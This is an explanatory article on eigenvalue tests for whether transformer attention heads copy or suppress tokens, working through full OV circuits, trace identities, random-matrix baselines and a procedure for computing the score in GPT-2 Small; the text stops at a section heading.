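# Eigenvalue tests for attention heads that copy or suppress tokens

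## What an attention head reads and writes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, predicts text one piece at a time. Its attention heads carry information from earlier pieces of the text to later ones. Some heads mostly copy, making a word they attend to more likely to come next, while others make it less likely. Eigenvalue tests distinguish the two kinds using only the model's weights, without running it on any text. The tests are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. They go back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which worked out the mathematics on transformers with one and two layers.

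The running example is GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019. It is small by today's standards, which makes it easy to analyze.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. A space before a word counts as part of the token, so "Hello" at the start of a text is token 15496, while " Hello" after a space is token 18435. Nothing in the numbering links the two, and a token-by-token analysis treats them as unrelated, which complicates any test of whether a head repeats "the same" token.

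At every position in the text, the model gives each vocabulary token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding 1 to a single logit therefore multiplies that token's odds against any other token by about 2.7. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

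In GPT-2 Small, the embedding matrix W_E holds one column of 768 numbers for each token, and the model starts by looking up the column for the token at each position. The unembedding matrix W_U holds one row of 768 numbers for each token, and the dot product of that row with the final vector is the token's logit. GPT-2 Small uses the same numbers for both matrices, so W_U is the transpose of W_E, but many other models learn them separately. The unembedding does not undo the embedding. 50,257 token vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another in 768 dimensions, so embedding "cat" and unembedding it again also gives many other tokens a sizeable logit. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers would do best to use W_U W_E as a table of which token tends to follow which, with "Obama" scoring high after "Barack".

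What happens in between takes place in the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 Small it has 768 numbers and begins as the token's embedding. Each of the 12 layers then adds the outputs of 12 attention heads and of an MLP, a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. Nothing overwrites the vector; the final one is simply the embedding plus everything the layers added. Because the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum as well, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. This is what makes it sensible to speak of one head's effect on the logits. (It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of each vector before a layer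 reads it.)

Rotating all of the residual stream's vectors, and counter-rotating every matrix that touches them, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 312th number in a vector therefore has no meaning of its own, and reading a head's raw weights directly reveals little because they are expressed in those coordinates. Tokens do have meaning, so the methods below multiply a head's weights by the matrices that connect them to tokens, until both ends of the calculation are tokens.

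### Where a head attends and what it writes

Each head has four matrices. Together with the embedding and unembedding, and with the products that the tests use, they look like this in GPT-2 Small, where each head works with vectors 64 numbers wide:

| Matrix | Shape | What it turns into what |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 768 × 50,257 | token into residual stream vector |
| W_U | 50,257 × 768 | residual stream vector into logits |
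| W_Q | 64 × 768 | residual stream vector into query |
| W_K | 64 × 768 | residual stream vector into key |
| W_V | 64 × 768 | residual stream vector into value |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | mixed values into the head's output |
| W_QK = W_Q^T W_K | 768 × 768 | a pair of residual stream vectors into an attention score |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | 768 × 768 | attended vector into the head's output |

Write x_i for the residual stream vector at position i. The head computes a query W_Q x_i for the current position and a key W_K x_j for each position j up to and including i. The dot product of query and key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), is the attention score. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then computes a value W_V x_j at each position, averages the values using those weights, and multiplies the average by W_O. What it adds to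 the residual stream at position i is

output_i = W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j) = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The second step is allowed because each A_ij is a scalar and can be moved past a matrix. W_Q and W_K appear only inside the attention weights, and only as the product W_QK, since the score before scaling is x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. W_O and W_V appear only outside the attention weights, and only as the product W_OV. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends to a token. Real implementations don't multiply the matrices together like this because it would be very slow, but the result is the same.

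The separation between the two circuits causes some of the mistakes that models make. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that, on attending back to "keep", help to produce both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The output of such a head depends on "keep" and not on whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The one-layer models they examined make many such mistakes.

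Heads within a layer run in parallel and add their outputs together, which is why researchers usually study them one at a time. It is less certain that a head is the natural unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simpler pieces, using a method that ignores head boundaries. The pieces they found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. A correct score for a single head may therefore describe only part of a larger mechanism.

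### From attended token to logits

Take the simplest transformer that has heads at all: an embedding, one layer of attention with no MLP, and an unembedding. Represent the token at position j by t_j, a list of 50,257 zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, so that W_E t_j picks out its embedding. The residual stream at position i ends up as the embedding W_E t_i plus the output of each head, and the unembedding turns the sum into logits:

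logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_heads Σ_j A_ij (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

Here A_ij and W_OV are different for each head. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, the table of likely successors again. Every other term follows one path: from the token at position j, through one head, to the logits at position i. The matrix in brackets,

M = W_U W_OV W_E,

is the head's full OV circuit. It has a column for every token the head might attend to and a row for every token whose logit it might change.

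The entry of M in the row for "war" and the column for "love" is the amount the head adds to the logit of "war" if it puts all its attention on "love". The column for "love" lists the changes to all 50,257 logits. If the head splits its attention, say 0.8 on "love" and 0.2 on "fair", it adds 0.8 times the "love" column and 0.2 times the "fair" column. Each diagonal entry is the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the size of a diagonal entry means little without the rest of its column. For example, a head that adds 2 to the logit of "love" and 3 to every other logit makes "love" less likely.

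Some papers use the transpose of M. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, treat vectors as rows and write the product as W_E W_OV W_U, so its rows correspond to the attended tokens. Transposing a matrix changes neither its diagonal nor its eigenvalues, so the tests give the same results.

For a one-layer model with no MLP, the formula is exact apart from layer normalisation, once the attention weights are known. For a head deep inside GPT-2 Small, it covers only one of many paths. By the time a head in the eleventh layer reads the residual stream at "love", ten layers have added to the token's original embedding. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) partly accounts for this by replacing W_E with the effective embedding, the token's vector after the first MLP layer. The rest is an approximation, and we can only find out how accurate it is by running the model. *Inferring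 Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) compared a copying score computed from M with a score based on what the heads of Llama-3.1 8B actually wrote when given short prompts. The correlation was 0.73 or 0.76, depending on whether the head could use the surrounding context. This makes M worth examining, but conclusions about a single head should still be checked by running the model.

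### Copying, suppression and induction

A copying head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. For example, if a sentence introduces John and Mary and continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the right next word is "John". GPT-2 Small predicts it mainly through three heads that attend to the earlier "John" and raise its logit. In the full OV circuit of such a head, diagonal entries tend to be positive and large relative to the other entries in their columns.

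A suppression head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, so its diagonal entries tend to be strongly negative. In an example from McDougall and colleagues, earlier parts of GPT-2 Small predict that "All's fair in love and" will continue with "love". A head in a later layer attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which improves the prediction by leaving more probability for "war".

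An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", the head attends to "sat", because it followed the first "cat", and raises the logit of "sat". Repeating this step reproduces the whole phrase. The rule works for any tokens, and Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. Their definition requires both prefix matching, which means attending to a position because the token before it equals the current token, and copying, which means raising the logit of the attended token.

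M captures only the copying half of an induction head's behavior. The other half, prefix matching, depends on the QK circuit and on a head in an earlier layer that supplies each position with information about the token before it (K-composition). An induction head and a head that copies names may have very similar full OV circuits, since they differ in where they attend.

### Why a summary number, and what an eigenvalue is

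Reading a head's M could in principle show what the head does, but the matrix is very large. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so M has about 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The model has 144 heads, each with its own M. Llama-3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, so each head's M has nearly 17 billion entries.

Looking at the matrix's largest entries is a quick way to find vivid examples, but Elhelo and Geva note two problems with it. Tokens with long embedding vectors fill the top of the list, and the top entries may all come from a handful of tokens. Elhelo and Geva instead list token pairs in advance (a country and its capital, a verb and its past tense, a token and itself) and count how often the second token ranks near the top when the head attends to the first. For suppression, they do the same with the signs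 reversed. This works, but it requires choosing the pairs. Eigenvalue tests don't require such a list, because eigenvalues depend on the whole matrix.

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. In symbols, Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. This definition makes sense only if the matrix's inputs and outputs are the same kind of thing. M meets this condition because its columns and rows list the same vocabulary in the same order.

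In a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog", a head's M might have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Attending to "cat" then adds 2 to the logit of "cat" and 1 to that of "dog", and attending to "dog" swaps these amounts. M maps (1, 1), equal parts of both tokens, to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It maps (1, −1), "cat" minus "dog", to itself, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Reversing every sign in M keeps the same eigenvectors but changes their eigenvalues to −3 and −1, so each eigenvector comes out pointing the opposite way.

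Some real matrices map no nonzero real vector to a multiple of itself. *Rotations and complex eigenvalues* (Joyce, 2015) works through the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates every vector in the plane by 90 degrees and has eigenvalues i and −i. A head with this matrix would raise "dog" when attending to "cat" and lower "cat" when attending to "dog", but neither token would affect itself. For a rotation by an angle θ, the eigenvalues are cos θ + i sin θ and cos θ − i sin θ. The textbook chapter *Complex Eigenvalues* shows that, in suitable coordinates, every real 2-by-2 matrix with complex eigenvalues is a rotation combined with a scaling by the absolute value of λ. Such eigenvalues always come in pairs that differ only in the sign of the imaginary part, so the imaginary parts cancel in their sum.

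For GPT-2 Small, M is a 50,257-by-50,257 matrix, so it has 50,257 eigenvalues, counting repeats. At most 64 of them are nonzero, because everything a head writes passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. The eigenvalue copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The first "cat" and "dog" matrix scores (3 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 1, its negative scores −1, and the quarter turn scores 0. A turn by 60 degrees, which gives each token a diagonal entry of 0.5, scores 0.5.

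## Why the signs of eigenvalues can reveal copying

A copying head in effect maps a token to itself, much as a matrix maps an eigenvector to a multiple of itself. Elhage and colleagues based their test on this similarity. They had no settled definition of a "copying matrix", partly because some heads in slightly larger models copy grammatical features such as plurality rather than particular words.

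### Sets of tokens that raise their own logits

Suppose that M, a head's full OV circuit, has an eigenvector v with a real eigenvalue λ. The vector v has one entry per token, so it describes a weighted set of tokens. When the head attends to those tokens in those proportions, it changes the logits by Mv. Since Mv = λv, the logits of those same tokens change in the same proportions, rising if λ is positive and falling if λ is negative.

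Such a set can be broad, like all plural words or all tokens that begin with a certain letter, or narrow, like the variants of one word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Elhage and colleagues offer these examples as a rough picture.

The picture needs one correction, because eigenvectors generally have entries of both signs and a head cannot attend to a token by a negative amount. We can write an eigenvector v as a − b, where a holds the positive weights and b holds the sizes of the negative ones. M is linear, so Mv = Ma − Mb, which is the effect of attending to the first group of tokens minus the effect of attending to the second. If λ is positive, moving attention from the second group to the first raises the first group's logits and lowers the second's. This is a pure shift of attention only if the two groups have the same total weight. The groups might be words for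 men and words for women, or singular and plural words.

These contrasts also determine how the head changes the model's predictions. In the "cat" and "dog" matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the eigenvector (1, 1) has the larger eigenvalue, 3, but it raises both logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The head affects the choice between the two words only through (1, −1), whose eigenvalue is 1.

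We can go from single eigenvectors to the whole head by writing each token as a sum of eigenvectors, which is possible for almost any matrix. M then multiplies each part of the sum by its own eigenvalue, so if all the eigenvalues are positive, no part is reversed. If the eigenvectors are also at right angles to one another, every token raises its own logit. If they aren't, some tokens may not.

### The eigenvalues add up to the diagonal

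The eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, because both sums equal the same coefficient of the characteristic polynomial, up to sign. The numerator of the eigenvalue copying score is therefore the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of each token's effect on its own logit.

Dividing that total by 50,257 gives the average effect for GPT-2 Small. A positive score therefore means that if the head attends to a token picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary, it raises that token's logit on average. For the average effect to be 1, the head's 64 nonzero eigenvalues must add up to 50,257, an average of about 785. The score's denominator, the sum of the absolute values, removes this dependence on scale, so doubling every entry of M leaves the score unchanged.

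If every token raises its own logit, the diagonal entries are all positive, so by the identity the eigenvalues have a positive sum. An individual eigenvalue can still be negative. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has a positive diagonal but eigenvalues 3 and −1. Each token here raises the other's logit more than its own, however, so one could reasonably argue that this isn't copying.

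Effects between different tokens do not contribute to the sum. Suppose a head raises " Hello" (with a leading space) when it attends to "Hello", and raises "Hello" when it attends to " Hello", but never raises the token it attends to. A person would say that it copies the word. Its matrix on these two tokens has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the score is 0. The positive eigenvalue belongs to the eigenvector (1, 1), which represents the two spellings as a set that raises itself, but it is canceled by the negative eigenvalue of (1, −1), which represents the contrast between them.

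The trace is easy to compute, so it can also serve as a shortcut. *ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents, uses the trace of M to estimate whether a head has more positive or more negative eigenvalues. But the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and a positive sum doesn't mean that most of them are positive. Eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 add up to 7, although three of the four are negative. Ferrando and colleagues describe the original test as a count of positive real eigenvalues, which would give this head 1 out of 4. Unlike the sum, this count does not determine the average effect of tokens on themselves.

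### What chance would produce

A positive score would be weak evidence of copying if most matrices had one. The usual baseline is the real Ginibre matrix, a square matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, much like a network's weights before training. Reversing the sign of every entry gives an equally likely matrix and reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common on average.

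Forrester and Nagao (2007) give the full eigenvalue distribution in *Eigenvalue statistics of the real Ginibre ensemble*. The density of real eigenvalues is the same at x and −x, and an N-by-N matrix from this ensemble has about √(2N/π) real eigenvalues. A GPT-2 Small head has 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and for N = 64 the formula gives six or seven real eigenvalues, with the rest complex.

M is a product of several matrices, though, so it is not a Ginibre matrix even before training. *The Product of m real N×N Ginibre matrices* (Akemann and Byun, 2022) studies products of m square Ginibre matrices. The density of their real eigenvalues is still symmetric about zero, and for large N the expected number of real eigenvalues is about √(2mN/π), or roughly nine for two 64-by-64 matrices. For an attention head, a simpler argument gives the same symmetry. Before training, W_V is as likely as −W_V, and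 swapping one for the other turns M into −M, whatever the embedding and unembedding are. Elhage and colleagues checked the OV circuits of their own randomly initialised models and found that the eigenvalues looked like those of Ginibre matrices.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, confirms the starting point in other models, although for the QK circuit. Li measured how much of each head's QK spectrum was imaginary at 22 training checkpoints of each of two Pythia models. Every head began at the Ginibre value. Training later moved the typical head below it, mostly after the heads had taken on their functions.

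A random matrix typically scores close to 0. The trace of an N × N Ginibre matrix with entries of variance 1 has a standard deviation of √N. The matrix's eigenvalues spread almost evenly over a disc of radius √N, so their absolute values average two thirds of √N and add up to about (2/3)N√N. Dividing the standard deviation by this sum gives a typical score of about 1.5/N in either direction, or 0.02 for N = 64. The spread for a real head may be wider, since trained embeddings concentrate in a small share of the available dimensions, but a score of 0.5 is still very unlikely to arise by chance.

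A head whose eigenvalues are all real and positive is even more extreme. Forrester and Nagao give the probability that every eigenvalue of an N × N Ginibre matrix is real as 2^(−N(N−1)/4). For N = 64 this is 2^(−1008), or about 1 in 10^303, and requiring every eigenvalue to be positive makes the probability smaller still. Such a spectrum must come from training. This does not establish that the head copies, however, because training could in principle produce positive eigenvalues in a head that does something else.

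### Ten heads out of twelve

Elhage and colleagues tried the test on a one-layer model with 12 heads and no MLP, where M describes a head's effect on the logits almost exactly. Ten of the 12 heads were "significantly copying" by the eigenvalue measure. This matched what the researchers saw in the largest entries of the heads' matrices, where most heads raised the logit of the token they attended to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens.

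Some of the copying found by hand was less direct. GPT-style vocabularies often have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but split "Ralph" without one into "R" and "alph". Some heads, on reaching "R", attended back to " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph". This repeats a name from earlier in the text, but the token the head raises differs from the token it attends to, so this contribution to M lies off the diagonal.

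Other measures agreed with the eigenvalue score. The diagonal entries were mostly positive, and the researchers also considered how often a token raised its own logit more than any other. In a two-layer model, the heads they had identified as induction heads also had strongly positive OV eigenvalues. These results are good evidence that the score reflects a real property of heads in small models. They are weaker evidence of how accurate the score is, because the comparison relies on the researchers' reading of the weights and gives no error rate. The measures are also not fully independent, because the trace identity guarantees that a head with a high score has diagonal entries that are positive on average.

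In a smaller model, the spectrum can be compared with the complete behavior. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models on sequences such as "John Mary John", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The vocabulary had eight tokens, six of them names. A model with one head learned to raise the logit of each name it attended to and to lower the other names slightly. It still failed because it attended to both names about equally, giving each a probability of about one half.

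A model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Adhikari interprets the first head's OV spectrum as copying without rotation or reversal. Half of the second head's eigenvalues were real and positive, and the other half were complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this mixture as copying combined with subtraction from the other name's logit. The heads' outputs support these interpretations, since the first head's output lay closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the second's lay closest to the right name's direction minus the wrong name's. Adding the two outputs cancels most of the wrong name's direction.

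Most of the evidence here comes from the heads' outputs. Each head is only four numbers wide, so M has at most four nonzero eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of a random 4-by-4 Ginibre matrix are all real with probability 1/8. Real eigenvalues are therefore much weaker evidence here than in a head of width 64, where they would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

### A perfect score without copying

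Now suppose a head's matrix on "cat" and "dog" has the rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4). The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Both are positive, so the score is (1 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 1, the highest possible.

Columns correspond to attended tokens, so when the head attends to "cat", it adds −1 to the logit of "cat" and 2 to the logit of "dog". When it attends to "dog", it adds −3 to "cat" and 4 to "dog". Attending to "cat" thus lowers the logit of "cat", and attending to either token raises "dog" relative to "cat", by 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. This looks more like promoting "dog" than copying.

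The eigenvectors explain how this can happen. They are (3, −2) for the eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 2. Both contrast "cat" with "dog", and the angle between them is only about 11 degrees. To build "cat", the vector (1, 0), out of two vectors that are so nearly parallel, we have to subtract one from the other:

(1, 0) = 1 · (3, −2) − 2 · (1, −1)

M leaves the first part alone and doubles the second:

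M (1, 0) = 1 · (3, −2) − 4 · (1, −1) = (−1, 2)

M reverses neither eigenvector, but "cat" is a small difference between two larger vectors, and after the doubling the subtracted vector outweighs the other. Projecting "cat" onto each eigenvector separately would not reveal this, because both projections are positive, whereas the true coefficients are 1 and −2.

The true coefficients come from a second set of vectors, the left eigenvectors, which are the eigenvectors of the transpose of M. As *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) explains for networks of neurons, the two sets coincide when the matrix is normal, meaning that it gives the same product with its transpose in either order. Otherwise they differ. Scale the two sets so that each left eigenvector has a dot product of 1 with its partner. If r_k and l_k are the k-th right and left eigenvectors, then token i has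 the following effect on its own logit:

M_ii = Σ_k λ_k r_k(i) l_k(i)

In a symmetric matrix the left and right eigenvectors are the same, so each product r_k(i) l_k(i) is a square and cannot be negative. If the eigenvalues are also positive, no token lowers its own logit. The matrix in the "cat" and "dog" example is not symmetric. Its left eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (−2, −3), and the sum for "cat" is 1 · 3 · 1 + 2 · 1 · (−2) = −1.

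The same gap affects other parts of a transformer. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examines it in a head's matrix of attention weights, A_ij. A head cannot attend to later positions, so every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the matrix's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. These give how much each position attends to itself but do not reflect its attention to earlier positions. M is not triangular in this way, so its eigenvalues should be less misleading, but the architecture does not force M to be normal.

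Elhage and colleagues note that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. They conclude that positive eigenvalues show a head to be "copying on average", which the trace identity makes exact. In the example, the two self-effects are −1 and 4, with an average of 1.5. They consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying because such spectra are improbable by default and agreed with the other measures in practice, but they do not call them proof. Similarly, a head with only negative eigenvalues lowers tokens' own logits on average but may raise some of them.

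Exceptions to the average also occur in trained models. *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers a six-layer model trained on Nietzsche's writings one character at a time. One of its 24 heads had a copying score of 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35. When this head attended to an opening bracket or a quotation mark, it raised that character's logit, as expected, but when it attended to a closing bracket, it lowered the closing bracket's logit. A head can therefore have the highest copying score in a model by a wide margin and still suppress a common character. Non-orthogonal eigenvectors may not be the cause here, since a score of 0.615 leaves room for eigenvalues with negative real parts.

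### What the symmetric part adds

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + M^T)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − M^T)/2. For a weighted set of tokens v, v^T M v measures how much attending to the set raises the set's own logits. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to this value because its terms cancel in pairs. The effect that a token or set of tokens has on its own logits through the head therefore comes entirely from the symmetric part.

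For the "cat" and "dog" example, the symmetric part has the rows (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 4). Its eigenvalues are (3 ± √26)/2, or about 4.05 and −1.05. The negative eigenvalue reveals self-suppression that the eigenvalues of M do not. Its eigenvector is about (0.995, 0.098), which is nearly pure "cat". The eigenvalues of the symmetric part are also the minimum and maximum of v^T M v over vectors of length 1, so −1.05 is the strongest self-suppression that any mixture of "cat" and "dog" with length 1 can produce.

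If M is normal, this second calculation is unnecessary. *Unstable modes in projection-based reduced-order models* (2018) states that, for a normal matrix, the possible values of v^T M v, with complex v allowed, fill exactly the smallest convex region that contains the eigenvalues. Every diagonal entry is one of these values, so no diagonal entry of a normal matrix can be lower than the smallest real part among the eigenvalues. In the example, the diagonal entry −1 lies well outside the interval from 1 to 2, so the matrix is not normal.

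The symmetric part of a real head will almost always have some negative eigenvalues, so it would be too strict to require that it have none. A head of width 64 ignores most mixtures of tokens. Let n be one that it ignores, so that Mn = 0, and add t times n to some other mixture u. The self-effect changes from u^T M u to u^T M u + t n^T M u. Unless n^T M u is zero for every u, some choice of u and t makes the result negative. To avoid this, the mixtures that the head ignores would have to be exactly those that its output never affects, which is unlikely with trained weights. The size of the negative eigenvalues relative to the positive ones is therefore more informative than their presence. The diagonal shows whether they correspond to actual tokens.

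### Positive eigenvalues do not make a matrix symmetric

In *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads*, Nemecek (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from Elhage and colleagues' results, inferring from positive real eigenvalues that the OV matrix is symmetric positive definite. This means that the matrix equals its own transpose and that v^T M v is positive for every nonzero v. Every symmetric positive definite matrix has positive eigenvalues, but not every matrix with positive eigenvalues is symmetric positive definite. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, but it is not symmetric, and v^T M v is −1 when v is the vector for "cat".

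These heads' matrices also cannot be positive definite, because a positive definite matrix has no zero eigenvalues. In GPT-2 Small, M has at least 50,193 zero eigenvalues and W_OV has at least 704. Such a matrix could at most be positive semidefinite, which allows v^T M v to be zero for nonzero v. Symmetry would still be a strange property for a head. If M is symmetric and attending to " Ralph" raises "alph", then attending to "alph" must raise " Ralph" by the same amount.

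A matrix with positive real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors is guaranteed to be diagonal, and hence symmetric, only in suitably chosen coordinates. In the example, the diagonal entries would be 1 and 2. But the new coordinates are amounts of (3, −2) and (1, −1) instead of amounts of "cat" and "dog", and a claim about copying concerns tokens. Nemecek uses the supposed symmetry to treat the OV circuit as a self-adjoint operator in a Hopf-algebra account of transformers. The eigenvalues that Elhage and colleagues observed do not support that step.

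## How to compute the copying score

For a head in GPT-2 Small, the copying score is quick to compute because a 64-by-64 matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full OV circuit M. Deciding what to include in the matrix takes more care, because the sign of a head's score can differ between two reasonable choices.

### The procedure

The calculation uses the head's own matrices, the embedding, the unembedding, and two lists of 768 learned weights from layer normalisation. The list g_head is for the head's layer, and g_final is for the step just before the unembedding. Below, diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

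```
E = W_E or the effective embedding      # 768 × 50,257
E = E, each column shifted to mean 0 and scaled to standard deviation 1
U = W_U · diag(g_final)                 # 50,257 × 768
U = U, each row shifted to mean 0       # layer norm's own centering
U = U − the average of U's rows         # centering over the vocabulary
G = E · U                               # 768 × 768, shared by all heads

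for each head:
    V = W_V · diag(g_head)              # 64 × 768
    S = V · G · W_O                     # 64 × 64
    λ = the eigenvalues of S
    score = real part of sum(λ) / sum(|λ|)
```

S is the product W_V W_E W_U W_O with layer normalisation included. The sum of the eigenvalues is real, so taking its real part only discards rounding errors. The sum should equal the sum of M's diagonal entries, by the trace identity. Checking the code this way takes little compute, because the diagonal entry for token i is the dot product of row i of U W_O and column i of V E.

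Before a vector enters a layer, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. All of these steps except the division are the same for every vector, so we can fold them into the next matrix, as Elhage and colleagues recommend. TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, does this by default when it loads a model.

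M leaves out the biases. The value bias adds the same vector to every value, and since the attention weights sum to 1, it contributes the same vector to the head's output whichever tokens the head attends to. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, likewise folded away the value biases before examining OV circuits. The bias of the final layer normalization becomes a fixed adjustment to each logit, separate from any head. In GPT-2 Small, this adjustment is 7.03 for a comma and about −3.8 for some very rare tokens. It favors " John" over " Mary" by 1.3, which by itself makes " John" about 3.7 times as likely.

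The division before the unembedding scales every head's contribution at a given position by the same positive number, which cancels in the score. But the division before the head uses each attended vector's own standard deviation, so it rescales the columns of M by different amounts. This keeps the signs of the diagonal entries but can change the eigenvalues and the score. The second line of the procedure therefore normalises each token's vector directly. This is exact for heads in the first layer, apart from any position information that the model adds to the embedding. It is an approximation for later heads, because the true standard deviation depends on everything the earlier layers have added.

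### Why a 64-by-64 matrix is enough

If we ignore layer normalisation, M = AB, where A = W_U W_O has 50,257 rows and 64 columns, and B = W_V W_E has 64 rows and 50,257 columns. The small matrix is BA.

Suppose v is an eigenvector of AB with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, so that ABv = λv. Multiplying both sides by B gives

BA(Bv) = λ(Bv)

Bv is therefore an eigenvector of BA with the same eigenvalue. It can't be zero, because ABv equals λv, which isn't zero. Swapping A and B in this argument shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of BA is also an eigenvalue of AB.

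The score adds eigenvalues up, so we also need repeated eigenvalues to occur equally often in both matrices. If A is n-by-m and B is m-by-n, their characteristic polynomials satisfy

det(λI_n − AB) = λ^(n−m) det(λI_m − BA)

For nonzero λ, this follows from computing the determinant of the block matrix with rows (λI_n, A) and (B, I_m) in two ways, once by eliminating the lower block and once by eliminating the upper one. The factor λ^(n−m) means that M has the eigenvalues of BA plus 50,193 further zeros, which add nothing to either sum in the score. The computation needed to find eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's size, so using BA reduces it by a factor of about 480 million.

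Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "pet", and a head of width 2. Let A have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let B have the rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Then

M = AB has the rows (2, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (2, −1, 0)

BA has the rows (2, 0) and (0, −1)

Attending to "cat" raises "cat" and "pet" by 2, attending to "dog" lowers "dog" and "pet" by 1, and attending to "pet" does nothing. M has zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 2, −1 and 0. BA has eigenvalues 2 and −1, so both matrices give a score of (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3.

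The small matrix also gives the sets of tokens behind each eigenvalue. If w is an eigenvector of BA, then Aw is an eigenvector of M with one entry per token. Here A maps the eigenvector (1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which represents "cat" plus "pet", and M doubles it. In a real model, sorting the entries of Aw by size shows the most prominent tokens in the set.

The division in layer normalisation can also change the score substantially. In this example, if it doubled the column for "dog" and left the others unchanged, the eigenvalues would be 2, −2 and 0, and the score would fall from 1/3 to 0.

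### Where swapping the factors goes wrong

Reversing the order of A and B in the product preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it generally changes the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors. It generally also changes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the three-token example, AB has singular values of about 2.93 and 1.18 and a Frobenius norm of √10, while BA has singular values of 2 and 1 and a norm of √5.

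This mistake led to a correction in the paper that introduced the copying test. Elhage and colleagues had drawn a diagram of how strongly second-layer heads in a small model read the output of first-layer heads. For the keys, they meant to compute the Frobenius norm of W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V and divide it by the norms of the two heads' matrices. W_Q and W_K come from the later head, and W_O and W_V from the earlier one. To save time, their library for low-rank matrices moved factors from one end of the product to the other. This is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm, so the library returned the norm of a different matrix.

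The library had mistakenly measured how much the later head builds its query from the same subspace that the earlier head writes to. An induction head should do this with the output of a previous-token head, so the diagram showed that connection clearly and hid others. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this diagram and not the copying scores, since those use eigenvalues.

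There is a correct shortcut for the norm:

‖AB‖² = trace of (A^T A)(B B^T)

Both matrices in brackets are only 64-by-64. In the example, A^T A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and B B^T has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so the trace of their product is 8 + 2 = 10, as it should be. The eigenvalues of this product are the squares of M's nonzero singular values.

### Raw or effective embedding

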